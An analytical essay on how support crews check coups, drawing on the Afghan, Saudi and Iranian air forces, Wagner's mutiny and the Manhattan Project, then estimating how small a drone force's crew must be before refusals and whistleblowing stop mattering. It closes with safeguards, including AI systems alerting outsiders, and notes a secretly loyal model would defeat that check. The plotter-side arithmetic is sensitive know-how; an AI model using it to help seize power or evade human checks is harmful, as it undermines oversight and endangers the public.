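A plotter who distrusts his country's technicians can hire foreigners, hide the purpose of the work, or use people he can quickly replace. Governments have done all three, usually for ordinary reasons such as a shortage of mechanics or a war. Their experience gives some idea of whether such workers obey and who else can stop the work.

### Afghan helicopters after the contractors left

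Between 2010 and the start of 2021, the United States spent more than $8.5 billion on Afghanistan's air forces. American-funded contractors did most of the maintenance, according to *Afghan Air Forces* (2022), a report by the Special Inspector General for Afghanistan Reconstruction (SIGAR), an American government watchdog. In March 2020, Afghan mechanics did 95 percent of the work on the air force's Soviet-designed Mi-17 helicopters, but no more than 40 percent on any of its six other types of aircraft. Contractors did all the work on the American Black Hawk helicopters, although the Afghan air force had 152 people in Black Hawk maintenance posts. American advisers said the air force had put some people in maintenance posts just so they could collect the pay.

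In 2017 American advisers expected Afghans to take over all maintenance of the Mi-17, their main helicopter, by 2019. But the Pentagon was replacing the Mi-17s with Black Hawks, partly because of Russia's annexation of Crimea and a shortage of Russian parts. In its 2023 report on why the Afghan forces collapsed, SIGAR found that the change delayed self-sufficiency in maintenance until at least 2030.

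In February 2020 the United States signed an agreement with the Taliban that required the contractors to leave with the troops. As they left in June 2021, the share of Black Hawks ready to fly fell from 77 to 39 percent, and the share of AC-208 light attack planes fell from 93 to 63 percent, according to *After US Withdrawal, Can Afghan Air Force Keep Planes Flying?* (2021). The former Afghan general Sami Sadat told SIGAR that 60 percent of the Black Hawks were out of action within months, about the same share as in June. Task & Purpose reported that the remaining contractors taught Afghan mechanics over Zoom.

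The contractors had also controlled the computer system that recorded what was in the supply depots. Former Afghan officials told SIGAR that they had almost no way to look up their stock after the contractors left.

The contractors' departure was only part of the reason for the fall in readiness. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Watchdog* quotes SIGAR as blaming the combined effect of the withdrawal and a Taliban offensive, which made the air force fly more. The government's collapse in August also had causes other than the grounded helicopters. SIGAR lists six causes, including poor morale and political interference in the army, and many units negotiated their surrender. Still, David Barno, a retired general who commanded the American forces there, said that withdrawing the contractors was like having "pulled all the sticks out of the Jenga pile".

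Washington made this decision, and no mechanic had to refuse an order or find out what his colleagues would do. Foreign maintenance crews can therefore give their home government a veto even if the workers would obey anyone who paid them. But this veto took effect slowly. In June nearly four in ten Black Hawks could still fly, which would be enough for a plotter who needed a few helicopters for two days.

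A ruler may not know that such a veto exists. An official close to President Ashraf Ghani told SIGAR that Ghani did not grasp how much his forces depended on outside support until the last months. When they reported carrying out 95 percent of operations independently, he had assumed that they were also doing the support work.

### Who could ground the Saudi air force

Saudi Arabia has depended on foreign technicians for much longer. In 1985 its air force had 17,000 people. Another 1,618 American contractors and 108 US Air Force personnel supported its programmes, and about 1,500 Pakistanis did much of the routine work on the flight line, according to the CIA's *Saudi Air Force Modernization* (1985). The CIA judged that the F-15 fighters would become much less ready if the Americans left, but that the older F-5s could operate without them as long as the Pakistanis stayed. Washington and Islamabad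 could therefore each ground a different part of the force by withdrawing its people.

The CIA's figures also show that extra flying can reduce readiness even when no technicians leave. In 1984 the Saudis began daily patrols over the Gulf, and within a month the share of their F-15s ready to fly fell from about 80 percent to just over 50. It recovered to 70 percent by early July. Heavy flying might likewise have grounded many of the Afghan air force's aircraft for a while even if its contractors had stayed, but the contractors would have been there to repair them.

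British staff have been just as important. Lewis and Templar (2018), in *UK Personnel Supporting the Saudi Armed Forces*, counted about 7,000 British officials, military personnel and employees of British contractors supporting Saudi forces. They interviewed former officials, managers and technicians and read government papers. The first agreement between the two governments, in 1973, called for Saudis to replace the foreigners, but in 1980 British officials privately doubted that the Saudi air force would ever work well without them. The main contractor, now called BAE Systems, had about 2,000 employees in Saudi Arabia that year and more than three times as many by 2018, though many of the newer employees were Saudis.

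Britain had promised much of this labour in advance. Under a 1986 agreement, British civilian and military personnel will remain available for "arming and support" of Saudi Tornado aircraft during an armed conflict. Foreign Office officials had objected that this could involve Britain in unlawful military adventures, but the government accepted the clause. The agreement also lets Britain suspend the whole arrangement if war breaks out. Lewis and Templar note that Britain had not used this right over Yemen, where Saudi Arabia has led a bombing campaign since 2015.

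CAAT, a British group that campaigns against the arms trade, quotes a former BAE employee who said that without the company's staff, Saudi jets would stop flying within 7 to 14 days. Nobody has tested his estimate. But even if he was right, a three-day coup would be over before a British decision to withdraw that support had much effect.

When Saudi aircraft began bombing northern Yemen in 2009, managers told foreign armourers, including British ones, to stop loading weapons. One armourer told Lewis and Templar that "the Saudis did it all" while the foreigners stood in the background and quietly pointed out safety mistakes. At night, he said, the foreigners still did the maintenance that kept the jets flying. The bombing could go on because they had been training Saudis to do their job.

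The British government has drawn a similar line between maintaining an aircraft and preparing it for a raid. According to the UK Defence Journal, a minister confirmed that Royal Air Force staff on loan to BAE had given "routine engineering support" to aircraft engaged in Yemen. In an answer published by Parallel Parliament, the Ministry of Defence said that its personnel did not prepare aircraft for operations there. Both statements can be true, but an aircraft needs both kinds of work, and a technician who does only routine work can more easily tell himself that he has no part in the bombing.

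Lewis and Templar found that some British workers who tried to report serious wrongdoing faced harassment from their employers and the Saudi authorities, and that some lacked the protection of British whistleblowing law. A foreign technician who discovered preparations for a coup might have even more reason to keep quiet. He could lose his job and his right to stay in the country, and he might not know which local officials to trust.

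Saudi Arabia has tried to reduce its dependence on foreign support. In June 2026 its base at Taif completed the first major overhaul of a Typhoon fighter outside the countries that build it, according to Defence Blog's *Saudi base completes first Typhoon heavy overhaul outside Europe*. Defence Security Asia's *Saudi Arabia Breaks Europe’s Monopoly on Eurofighter Typhoon Heavy Maintenance* calls the work independent, but the announcement came from BAE's Saudi branch. The jets no longer have to fly to Europe for this service, which removes one way for a foreign government to withhold it, though the British government can still recall its own citizens.

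Foreign governments sometimes refuse military support. In April 2015 Pakistan's parliament voted to stay neutral in Yemen after Saudi Arabia asked for troops, aircraft and ships. In a coup, though, Britain might prefer the plotters. Even if it didn't, it would have the same difficulty as a satellite company, because withdrawing every technician would ground the loyal squadrons as well as the rebel ones.

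### Iran's F-14s

Iran kept its American F-14 fighters flying after it lost its foreign technicians. It had bought 79 of the fighters before the 1979 revolution. The Americans then left, and according to an Iranian pilot in Smithsonian magazine's *Persian Cats*, many Iranian technicians went with them. The new government jailed some of those who stayed and killed several. Another officer said that departing employees of Hughes, which made the fighters' long-range missiles, sabotaged 16 of the missiles. Iran had more than 200 others in sealed cases, and its technicians later repaired the 16 with parts stolen from the US Navy.

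Most of the F-14s were out of order when war with Iraq began in September 1980, but within days about a dozen were flying patrols. Sources disagree about how many Iran kept in working order after that. The CIA's *Iran's Air Force* (1984) put the number at 10 to 15 of the remaining 70. The CIA's earlier *Operational Status of Iranian Aircraft* gave 14 to 20 at the end of 1983. Smithsonian magazine, which relied heavily on Iranian pilots, gives 40 for 1984 and 25 for 1986. The pilots may have been defending their reputation, and the CIA had to rely partly on photographs of airfields, so the true figure could lie in between.

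The sources also disagree about the cause. The CIA emphasized the American ban on selling spare parts, whereas Smithsonian magazine blames heavy flying and a shortage of qualified mechanics. Iran found ways around the shortages of both parts and mechanics. Mechanics took parts from the roughly 50 F-14s that couldn't fly, and Iranian agents abroad obtained others, according to The National Interest's *The F-14 Tomcat is the Backbone of the Iranian Air Force*. The CIA reported that about 120 foreign technicians, among them Filipinos and Koreans, did or supervised the most difficult maintenance on Iran's aircraft. A state company began overhauling the F-14s in 1981. Iran still had about ten in working order when war broke out in February 2026, according to an estimate in The Space Review's *The last days of the Persian Cats*. Israeli air strikes destroyed most or all of them that March.

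When a supplier and its technicians leave, a force may shrink without disappearing. By the CIA's count, Iran lost the use of about four fifths of its F-14s. The loss was crippling in a war with Iraq, but the fifteen jets it could still use would have been enough to bomb a palace in a coup.

Iran's rulers feared a coup, so during at least one period they forbade fighter aircraft on defensive patrols to come within 65 kilometres of major cities. They attached clerics and political advisers to air bases, about one adviser for every 100 people, and gave officers land, cheap housing and scarce goods. They also kept some of the homafaran, the technicians who had rebelled in 1979, in service against their will because nobody could replace them.

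The government could make technicians come to work, but it couldn't be sure what they did to the aircraft. The CIA reported that ground crews had sabotaged fighters, causing one F-5 to crash in 1982 and several F-14s to make emergency landings. Some pilots became so worried that they asked doctors to ground them. The CIA thought that the technicians' resentment of the better-treated pilots explained much of the sabotage, but it didn't say whether the culprits were the men held against their will.

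### Foreign recruits and the Wagner mutiny

Rulers have also hired foreigners to do the fighting. Bahrain's royal family is Sunni, but most Bahraini citizens are Shia. The political scientist Laurence Louër argued in 2013 that the family protects itself from coups by keeping Shia out of the security forces and recruiting Sunnis from abroad, including Pakistan, Syria and Yemen. When mass protests began in February 2011, these forces shot at demonstrators and did not split. They may have obeyed partly because they were foreign. Conscripts in Tehran had found relatives in the crowd in 1979, but a policeman from Pakistan was unlikely to have any in Manama. He also owed the king his job and his right to live there.

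But Bahraini Sunnis in the same forces also obeyed, and Saudi and Emirati units arrived in March to support them, so it is hard to say how much difference the foreigners made.

The United Arab Emirates went further in its choice of recruits. In May 2011 The New York Times reported that Erik Prince, the founder of the security company Blackwater, was forming a battalion of foreigners there, many of them Colombians. Its possible tasks included putting down internal revolts. According to the newspaper, Prince didn't want Muslims, because he thought they might not be willing to kill other Muslims. The battalion never faced a revolt, so nobody knows whether the Colombians would have been willing to put one down.

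A technician hired abroad would probably have few ties to the people in the square. In the Gulf, however, the ruler hires the foreigners. Foreigners hired this way help a president who wants to use his forces against parliament, but hinder a colonel who wants to depose him.

Hired men may follow their commander against their employer. Wagner was a private Russian military company that fought in Ukraine under its founder, Yevgeny Prigozhin. President Vladimir Putin later said that the state had paid its fighters about 86 billion roubles, roughly a billion dollars, in one year. In June 2023 the defence ministry ordered Wagner's men to sign contracts with it, which would have ended Prigozhin's control. On the night of 23 June he sent them into Russia instead. They occupied the army's southern headquarters in Rostov-on-Don without a fight, and a column drove to within about 200 kilometres of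 Moscow. On the way they shot down several Russian military aircraft and killed the crews. Prigozhin called off the march the next day in return for a promise of safety, and died in a plane crash two months later.

Wagner's mutiny helps show whether control of supplies is a check on coups, although Singh's definition of a coup leaves out attacks by mercenaries and Prigozhin said he wanted to remove the heads of the military, not the president. Wagner depended on the defence ministry for artillery shells, and Prigozhin had complained for months that the ministry was withholding them. He was still able to mutiny because his men already had enough vehicles, fuel and missiles for a one-day march.

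Most of the Russian army neither joined Wagner's mutiny nor tried to stop it. If a plotter hired a company to run his drone workshops and then fell out with its owner, the company's staff would probably stand aside in a similar way. The owner pays them and gives them their orders, so he could stop all the workshops at once by refusing to cooperate.

### Building the atomic bomb without being told

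During the Second World War, the American atomic bomb project employed about 125,000 people at its height, and most of them did not know what they were making. Officials divided the work so that each person learned only what their job required. At Oak Ridge in Tennessee, young women, many just out of high school, sat at panels and turned knobs to keep needles within a set range. They were controlling machines that separated the uranium for the Hiroshima bomb, and they did it well without knowing any of the physics.

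The Army took charge of the project in 1942, and the bomb stayed secret from most workers and the public for about three years, until President Harry Truman announced it on 6 August 1945. But the Army's official history lists more than 1,500 investigations of leaks. In March 1944 a Cleveland newspaper printed a story about a secret town in New Mexico where scientists were working on some terrible weapon. Soviet intelligence learned far more, because it had sources such as the physicist Klaus Fuchs inside the Los Alamos laboratory, where the bomb was designed.

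In 1943, a Senate committee led by Truman that investigated wasteful military spending also began asking about the project's enormous factories. The secretary of war asked Truman to stop, and he did. That request came from a lawful government in the middle of a world war, and a general preparing a coup in peacetime would have more trouble justifying a similar one.

The people who objected were among those who knew about the bomb. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left Los Alamos in late 1944, after learning that Germany had no bomb. In July 1945 seventy scientists at the project's Chicago laboratory signed a petition against using the bomb on Japan without first giving it a chance to surrender on stated terms. The petition did not reach Truman before the attack. The knob-turners at Oak Ridge had no chance to object, but there is little sign they would have. They knew they were working for the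 war, and many celebrated when they heard what they had helped to do. The project therefore shows that a government can keep a very large workforce ignorant for years, but it is much weaker evidence that keeping people ignorant can get them to do work they would otherwise refuse.

The workers learned the secret on the day the first bomb fell. They could have stopped work then, but that would not have prevented the bombing of Nagasaki three days later, because the material for the second bomb had already left the factories.

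### The lorry drivers of Operation Spiderweb

Ukraine's attack on Russian air bases in June 2025 relied on a few people who apparently did not know they were taking part. President Volodymyr Zelensky said that the operation took a little over eighteen months to prepare and used 117 drones, each with its own pilot. Russian drivers carried the drones across Russia in lorries. According to Russian news reports, the drivers told investigators that they thought they were delivering wooden cabins and that someone phoned to tell them where to stop. The plan did not require them to know more, though drivers under arrest have a strong reason to claim ignorance.

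The plan stayed secret until the lorries' roofs opened. Videos from that day appear to show bystanders throwing stones at the drones as they took off and climbing onto a lorry to stop them. By then it was too late to save the aircraft, but within hours the police were looking for similar lorries. Zelensky said that Ukraine had already withdrawn the people who helped to prepare the attack. The drivers were still in Russia, where investigators could question them about who had hired them.

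Spiderweb needed each driver only once, but a junta that has to hold a capital needs drivers every day, and after the first attack they will know what they are carrying. A munitions technician may believe he is arming drones for an exercise, but he will notice when they come back without their bombs, and the crews will see news of the attack on their phones. The plotters can shut down the phone network and keep the crews in their barracks, but the crews will then realize that this is no ordinary exercise. To keep deceiving them, the plotters need a story that explains the attack, such as a claim that the other side started the coup.

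### From bartender to chief drone technician

Drone technicians are easier to replace than aircraft mechanics. Maksym, the chief technician in the uncrewed systems unit of Ukraine's 5th "Scythian" Brigade, was a bartender in Kharkiv before the full-scale invasion, according to 112.ua's *Ukraine Establishes Frontline Drone Repair Shops in Every Combat Unit*. He now works with a computer, a soldering station and equipment for loading firmware. However, he had time to learn, and the article doesn't report how long he took.

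A notice for a similar job, the Unmanned Systems Forces' *Drone Repair Technician* (2026), lists soldering, electronics and mechanical skills and knowledge of how drones are built. It doesn't list a degree, and experience with model aircraft or radio-controlled devices is an advantage. A plotter could find people with those skills at a hobby club or a phone repair shop.

Training times are better documented for pilots than for technicians. Matlack and Gill (2026) report in *Teaching the humans in the loop* that Ukrainian recruits get 51 days of basic training, and that future drone operators then spend five weeks at a first specialist centre. That makes 86 days if there is no gap, and many go on to further courses. The 3rd Army Corps' school also teaches drone engineering, but the length of its courses varies with each student's needs. If a technician's first course took as long as a pilot's,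 a coup plotter who started with trained soldiers would need about five weeks to train beginner technicians. Some would take longer, because manufacturers told Matlack and Gill that the average recruit has few technical skills.

Maintaining aircraft takes far more training. The basic course that contractors designed for Afghan mechanics would normally have lasted about 900 hours, or more than 22 weeks at 40 hours a week. The Americans cut it to 600 hours, or 15 weeks, and left the rest to be taught later at a centre in Kabul, which opened late. Commanders of Afghanistan's special operations air wing expected even their experienced Mi-17 mechanics to need about six years to switch to the Black Hawk. If those mechanics had refused to work, their commanders could not have trained replacements during a coup.

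Five weeks is too long to train replacements for technicians who refuse to work on the first morning of a coup, but a plotter could have a second crew ready if he began two months earlier. Many armies are now expanding their forces, so he could present the training as part of an expansion and choose the crew himself.

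## How small the support group must be before refusal stops mattering

A plotter who can train his own support crew in five weeks needs to know how many people to train. For a fleet of 1,000 small drones and 100 ground robots, each making one flight or trip a day, that number depends on how long the fleet has to operate, how many machines it loses and how much of the work can be automated.

### A crew for 1,000 drones and 100 robots

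An FPV strike team has three to six people, including a pilot, a navigator, a technician and guards, according to Resilience Media. Only the technician is support crew, but most teams also need a driver. StrategyPage's *Drone Operators and Losses* reports that a team can use dozens of drones on a busy day, so the estimate below assumes 20.

A robot commander in Ukraine's Khartiia Brigade said ground robots used to last 12 to 15 missions, but near Kupiansk they now last three or four because of FPV drones and mines (Mukhina, 2026, *Ukrainian robot commander calls ground robots "Persian elephants"*). The estimate uses the shorter lifespan for wartime losses and the longer one for low losses, although robots in a quiet capital might last even longer.

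| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Flights per drone team | 20 a day | Assumed |
| Support crew per drone team | A technician and a driver | Sourced |
| Drones lost per flight | 80% in wartime, 5% with low losses | Assumed |
| Preparing a new drone | 30 minutes | Sourced (Taisra's workshop) |
| Life of a ground robot | 3.5 trips in wartime, 13.5 with low losses | Sourced (Mukhina) |
| Adapting a new ground robot | 40 hours | One week is sourced, one technician is assumed |
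| Loading, hauling and checking a ground robot | 3 hours a trip | Assumed |
| Machines that need repair when they return | 1 in 10 | Assumed |
| Time per repair | 45 minutes for a drone, 8 hours for a robot | Sourced for drones, assumed for robots |
| Share of work automated | None, or 90% | Assumed |

If everyone works eight hours, the force needs about 340 support people on an average wartime day. The drone teams have 100 technicians and drivers. Another 38 people load, haul and check the ground robots, 50 prepare new drones, 143 adapt new ground robots, and 9 repair the machines that come back. With low losses, the total is about 196, because far fewer machines need replacing.

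If the fleet operates for only one day, technicians can prepare the machines beforehand and repair them afterwards, so the force needs 138 people during the operation, whatever the losses. Over a month people need days off, so the force needs 1.4 times the number who work on an average day. Over a year it needs about 1.6 times the average day's number, because each person also needs six weeks for leave, illness and training.

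| Support crew, without pilots | One day | One month | One year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wartime losses | 140 | 480 | 540 |
| Low losses | 140 | 270 | 310 |
| Low losses, 90% automated | 14 | 49 | 56 |

The bottom row assumes that people do a tenth of this work on the first day, but no army can yet automate the other 90 percent. Over longer periods, people also have to maintain the repair robots. If each robot needs half an hour of upkeep for every hour it runs, the human share rises to 18 percent.

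The automated share changes the answer most, since it cuts the crew by more than four fifths. For present-day forces, the input that matters most is the number of flights per team. Resilience Media estimates that flying the 19,000 FPV drones a day that Ukraine aims to produce would take tens of thousands of specialists. If that means 20,000 people in teams of five, each team would fly fewer than five drones a day. At five flights per team, the one-day crew would be about 440 instead of 140.

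In wartime, the 100 ground robots take more work than the 1,000 drones, because a technician spends a week adapting each robot, which then lasts only three or four trips. A unit that lost robots so quickly would probably skip some of that work. If adapting each robot took a day, the crew needed for a wartime month would fall from 480 to about 315. The assumed loss of 29 robots a day is also high. Bidochko cites a manufacturer who said in late 2025 that one brigade was losing two to five a day.

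The one-year figures assume someone else keeps building the drones. If the force had to assemble its own, it would need about 320 more people in wartime, based on the two hours per FPV drone given in Glavnoe's *Workshop in Kharkiv*. A volunteer workforce may have to be far larger. The Christian Science Monitor's *On Ukraine’s homefront, a DIY drone industry helps fill military’s needs* describes a group whose 1,200 volunteers assembled about 700 drones a week. At two hours a drone, each volunteer would have averaged little more than an hour of assembly a week, so either most of them did very little assembly or each drone took them much longer.

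Updating the drones adds fewer people to the support group. According to a 2024 analysis quoted by RUSI, drones need new software, sensors and radios every six to twelve weeks. But even at a loss rate of 5 percent a day, the average drone in this fleet lasts only 20 days, so most updates would come built into replacement drones.

### Fewer people than a battalion

The one-day figures matter most to a plotter because an average coup, once under way, lasts about 13 hours, according to *How to Seize a Country*, Time's article about Luttwak's handbook.

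A battalion usually has 300 to 1,000 soldiers, so if Forethought's comparison involves three battalions, they would have roughly 900 to 3,000. The fleet's 50 drone teams each need a pilot and a navigator, and its ground robots need 100 drivers, since each machine generally needs its own operator. With 140 support workers, the fleet needs about 340 people to operate for one day, about as many as a small battalion.

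Automation could shrink this group to the size of the forces behind the smallest successful coups. If each operator controlled five machines, as some pilots in Lasar's Group do, and software replaced the navigators, 30 operators would be enough. With 14 support workers, the group would have 44 people, fewer than the 60 soldiers who deposed the president of Dahomey in 1967.

These comparisons cover only the number of people involved, and nobody knows whether 1,000 drones and 100 robots could keep the rest of an army in its barracks as well as three battalions could. Plotters who used battalions also didn't have to recruit every soldier in them, because most soldiers followed their officers. A plotter with drones may be able to rely on his technicians to obey in the same way.

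### Sixty-one refusals out of 200

With low losses, the fleet has about 200 support workers on an average day, and about 60 of them do workshop jobs that can wait. If the other workers could take over the urgent jobs, the force could keep operating for a while without any 60 of its support workers, so stopping it during that time would take more than about 60 refusals.

Suppose each worker has a 20 percent chance of refusing and decides independently of the others. On average 40 people refuse, and the total is seldom far from 40. The chance that at least 61 refuse is about 1 in 3,600. (If the force could spare only 59, so that 60 refusals were enough, it would be about 1 in 2,000.)

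Now suppose the workers follow each other. Half the time nobody refuses, and half the time 80 of them (40 percent) do, which is enough to stop the force. The average is still 40 refusals, but coordination has raised the chance of a halt from less than 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2.

If Singh is right about coups, the workers would behave more like the coordinated group. A plotter could surround a hesitant technician with his own supporters, a trick for winning over politicians that a War on the Rocks review of Singh's book describes. But workers can persuade each other too, as the RAF strikers did in 1946.

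Coordination can make a halt less likely. If each worker independently had a 40 percent chance of refusing, about 80 would refuse and a halt would be almost certain. If instead 80 percent refused half the time and nobody refused the other half, the chance of a halt would fall to 1 in 2. A plotter therefore benefits from keeping opponents apart when they are few and scattered, but if most of his crew dislikes him, he does better when they all watch each other and wait.

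The calculation also assumes that workers are interchangeable, but often they aren't. In the workshop of Ukraine's Korsar battalion, one soldier assembles and solders drones, another looks after signal repeaters and ground equipment, and a third installs and tests firmware, according to ArmyInform's *Every drone has its own personality* (2026). If each has a 20 percent chance of refusing, there is a 49 percent chance that the workshop loses at least one of them. It might find a replacement fairly quickly, though, because the brigade originally staffed the workshop with soldiers who already understood electronics and could solder.

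A smaller crew can be more likely to halt a force by refusing to work. Suppose 20 workers support a more automated force that can spare six of them, the same 30 percent as before. If each worker independently has a 20 percent chance of refusing, the chance of a halt is about 9 percent. That is much higher than for the crew of 200, because the share of workers who refuse varies more in a small group. If the force needs all 20, the chance is 99 percent.

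A small crew helps the plotter because he can choose its members. If he needs 20 people and finds 20 who each have only a 1 percent chance of refusing, there is an 82 percent chance that all of them will work. Finding 200 such people would be much harder. So refusal stops being much of an obstacle once the crew is small enough for him to choose every worker himself, or once he can spare more people than are likely to refuse together.

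### One warning is enough

A crew needs 61 people to stop the force by refusing, but it may need only one to expose the plot. If each person has a 1 percent chance of warning outsiders and decides independently, the chance that at least one of n people does so is

1 − 0.99^n

Somebody gives a warning 87 percent of the time in a group of 200 people and 18 percent of the time in a group of 20. The chance falls below one half in groups of fewer than 69. By this measure, the present-day crew of 140 for one day would probably expose the plot, and the automated crew of 14 probably would not.

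These figures assume that people act independently, so they are too high if colleagues tend to react alike. A cover story that convinces one member of a crew, for example, will probably convince the others. Suppose the 200 people work in ten crews of 20, and everyone in a crew either warns outsiders or stays silent. Each person still has a 1 percent chance of giving a warning, but the chance that anybody gives one falls from 87 percent to about 10 percent. Reacting alike therefore makes a strike more likely and a warning less likely.

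Only people who learn about the plot in time can warn anyone. If 30 of the 140 workers discover it beforehand, the chance of a warning is 26 percent, compared with 76 percent if all of them do. The plotter can keep more workers from finding out by hiding the purpose of the work, but preparing the machines months ahead gives those who know longer to report it. If 20 people know about the plot for five months and each has a 1 percent chance of reporting it each month, the chance that at least one does is 63 percent. Somebody must also act on the warning in time, which the Kenyan authorities failed to do in 1982.

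### Who should control the workshops and the warheads

Armies could extend some of Forethought's safeguards against AI-enabled coups to support crews.

The proposal to split command among several officers would work differently if applied to support, where splitting helps only if each organisation does something the others can't. Suppose one organisation arms the drones and another maintains them, and each has an independent 50 percent chance of refusing. If the plotter needs both, the chance that at least one refuses and stops him is 75 percent. If either can do the other's work, stopping him requires both to refuse, and the chance of that is 25 percent.

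Separation slows repairs. When a batch of drones had a video fault, an engineer in Taisra's workshop fixed it in an hour. Sending them to the manufacturer would have taken two days in each direction. McCormick and Davila, who want workshops to make more of their own decisions, write for the Modern War Institute that a commander should set limits on which parts technicians may substitute and which firmware changes they may make. Technicians would decide anything within those limits, and the rest would go to an engineering authority. An army could keep most of that speed and still require outside approval for the few changes that affect who can command a drone.

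Buying from several suppliers, as Forethought recommends, gives less protection if they all use AI from the same developer, who could then compromise them all. It also makes more work for technicians. The firmware specialist in the Korsar workshop told ArmyInform that the large number of drone models is his biggest problem, and that he would choose a few of the best and build more of them. Common standards can reduce this work. Bidochko reports that they let more than 200 manufacturers supply something close to a single fleet of ground robots, though many of the parts still don't match. But Ukraine plans and tracks the robots' missions through one system, Delta, so whoever controlled Delta could disrupt the work of robots from many makers.

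Protected ways to report a plot would help most when the crew is small. Forethought recommends secure reporting channels and protection from retaliation for people who work on advanced AI. If similar protection raised each technician's chance of giving a warning from 1 to 3 percent, the chance that a crew of 20 would expose the plot would rise from 18 to 46 percent. The chance would rise less for a crew of 200, because it would already be 87 percent. The main drawback is that false alarms have to be investigated. If one in a thousand of Ukraine's 80,000 drone personnel made a mistaken report each year, there would be 80 cases to look into, and the investigators should not be under the command of the officers being reported.

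Forethought suggests that AI systems could also alert independent outsiders when someone asks them for help with a coup. Automated workshops might then keep part of the check that human technicians provide. But if a hundred repair robots all run the same model, and someone has made that model secretly loyal to the plotter, none of them will give a warning.

Arming is probably the best place to require human authorization, because it usually has to happen shortly before an attack. Forethought proposes that several people approve orders to large groups of autonomous weapons, with more approvals for bigger changes in objectives and possibly a court veto on unlawful orders. The approval requirement could cover arming too. If a second person from outside the unit took two minutes to approve each warhead, 1,000 flights a day would take 33 hours of work, enough to occupy about four people. The delay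 could lead to deaths at the front, so an army might apply the rule only to depots and bases elsewhere, including those near the capital. The army would also have to limit how many machines stay armed, or a plotter could use those already approved for another purpose.

Forethought gives no figures for what its proposals would cost. It acknowledges that many security measures could reduce productivity, and that a leader who wants power could remove some of them. It still expects them to help, because some leaders would attempt a coup only if an easy opportunity arose. Measures that barely slow the army down are also harder to remove, because a leader can't plausibly blame them for inefficiency. In peacetime, at least, it would be hard to argue that the army needs to remove four people who check warheads at a depot in order to work faster.
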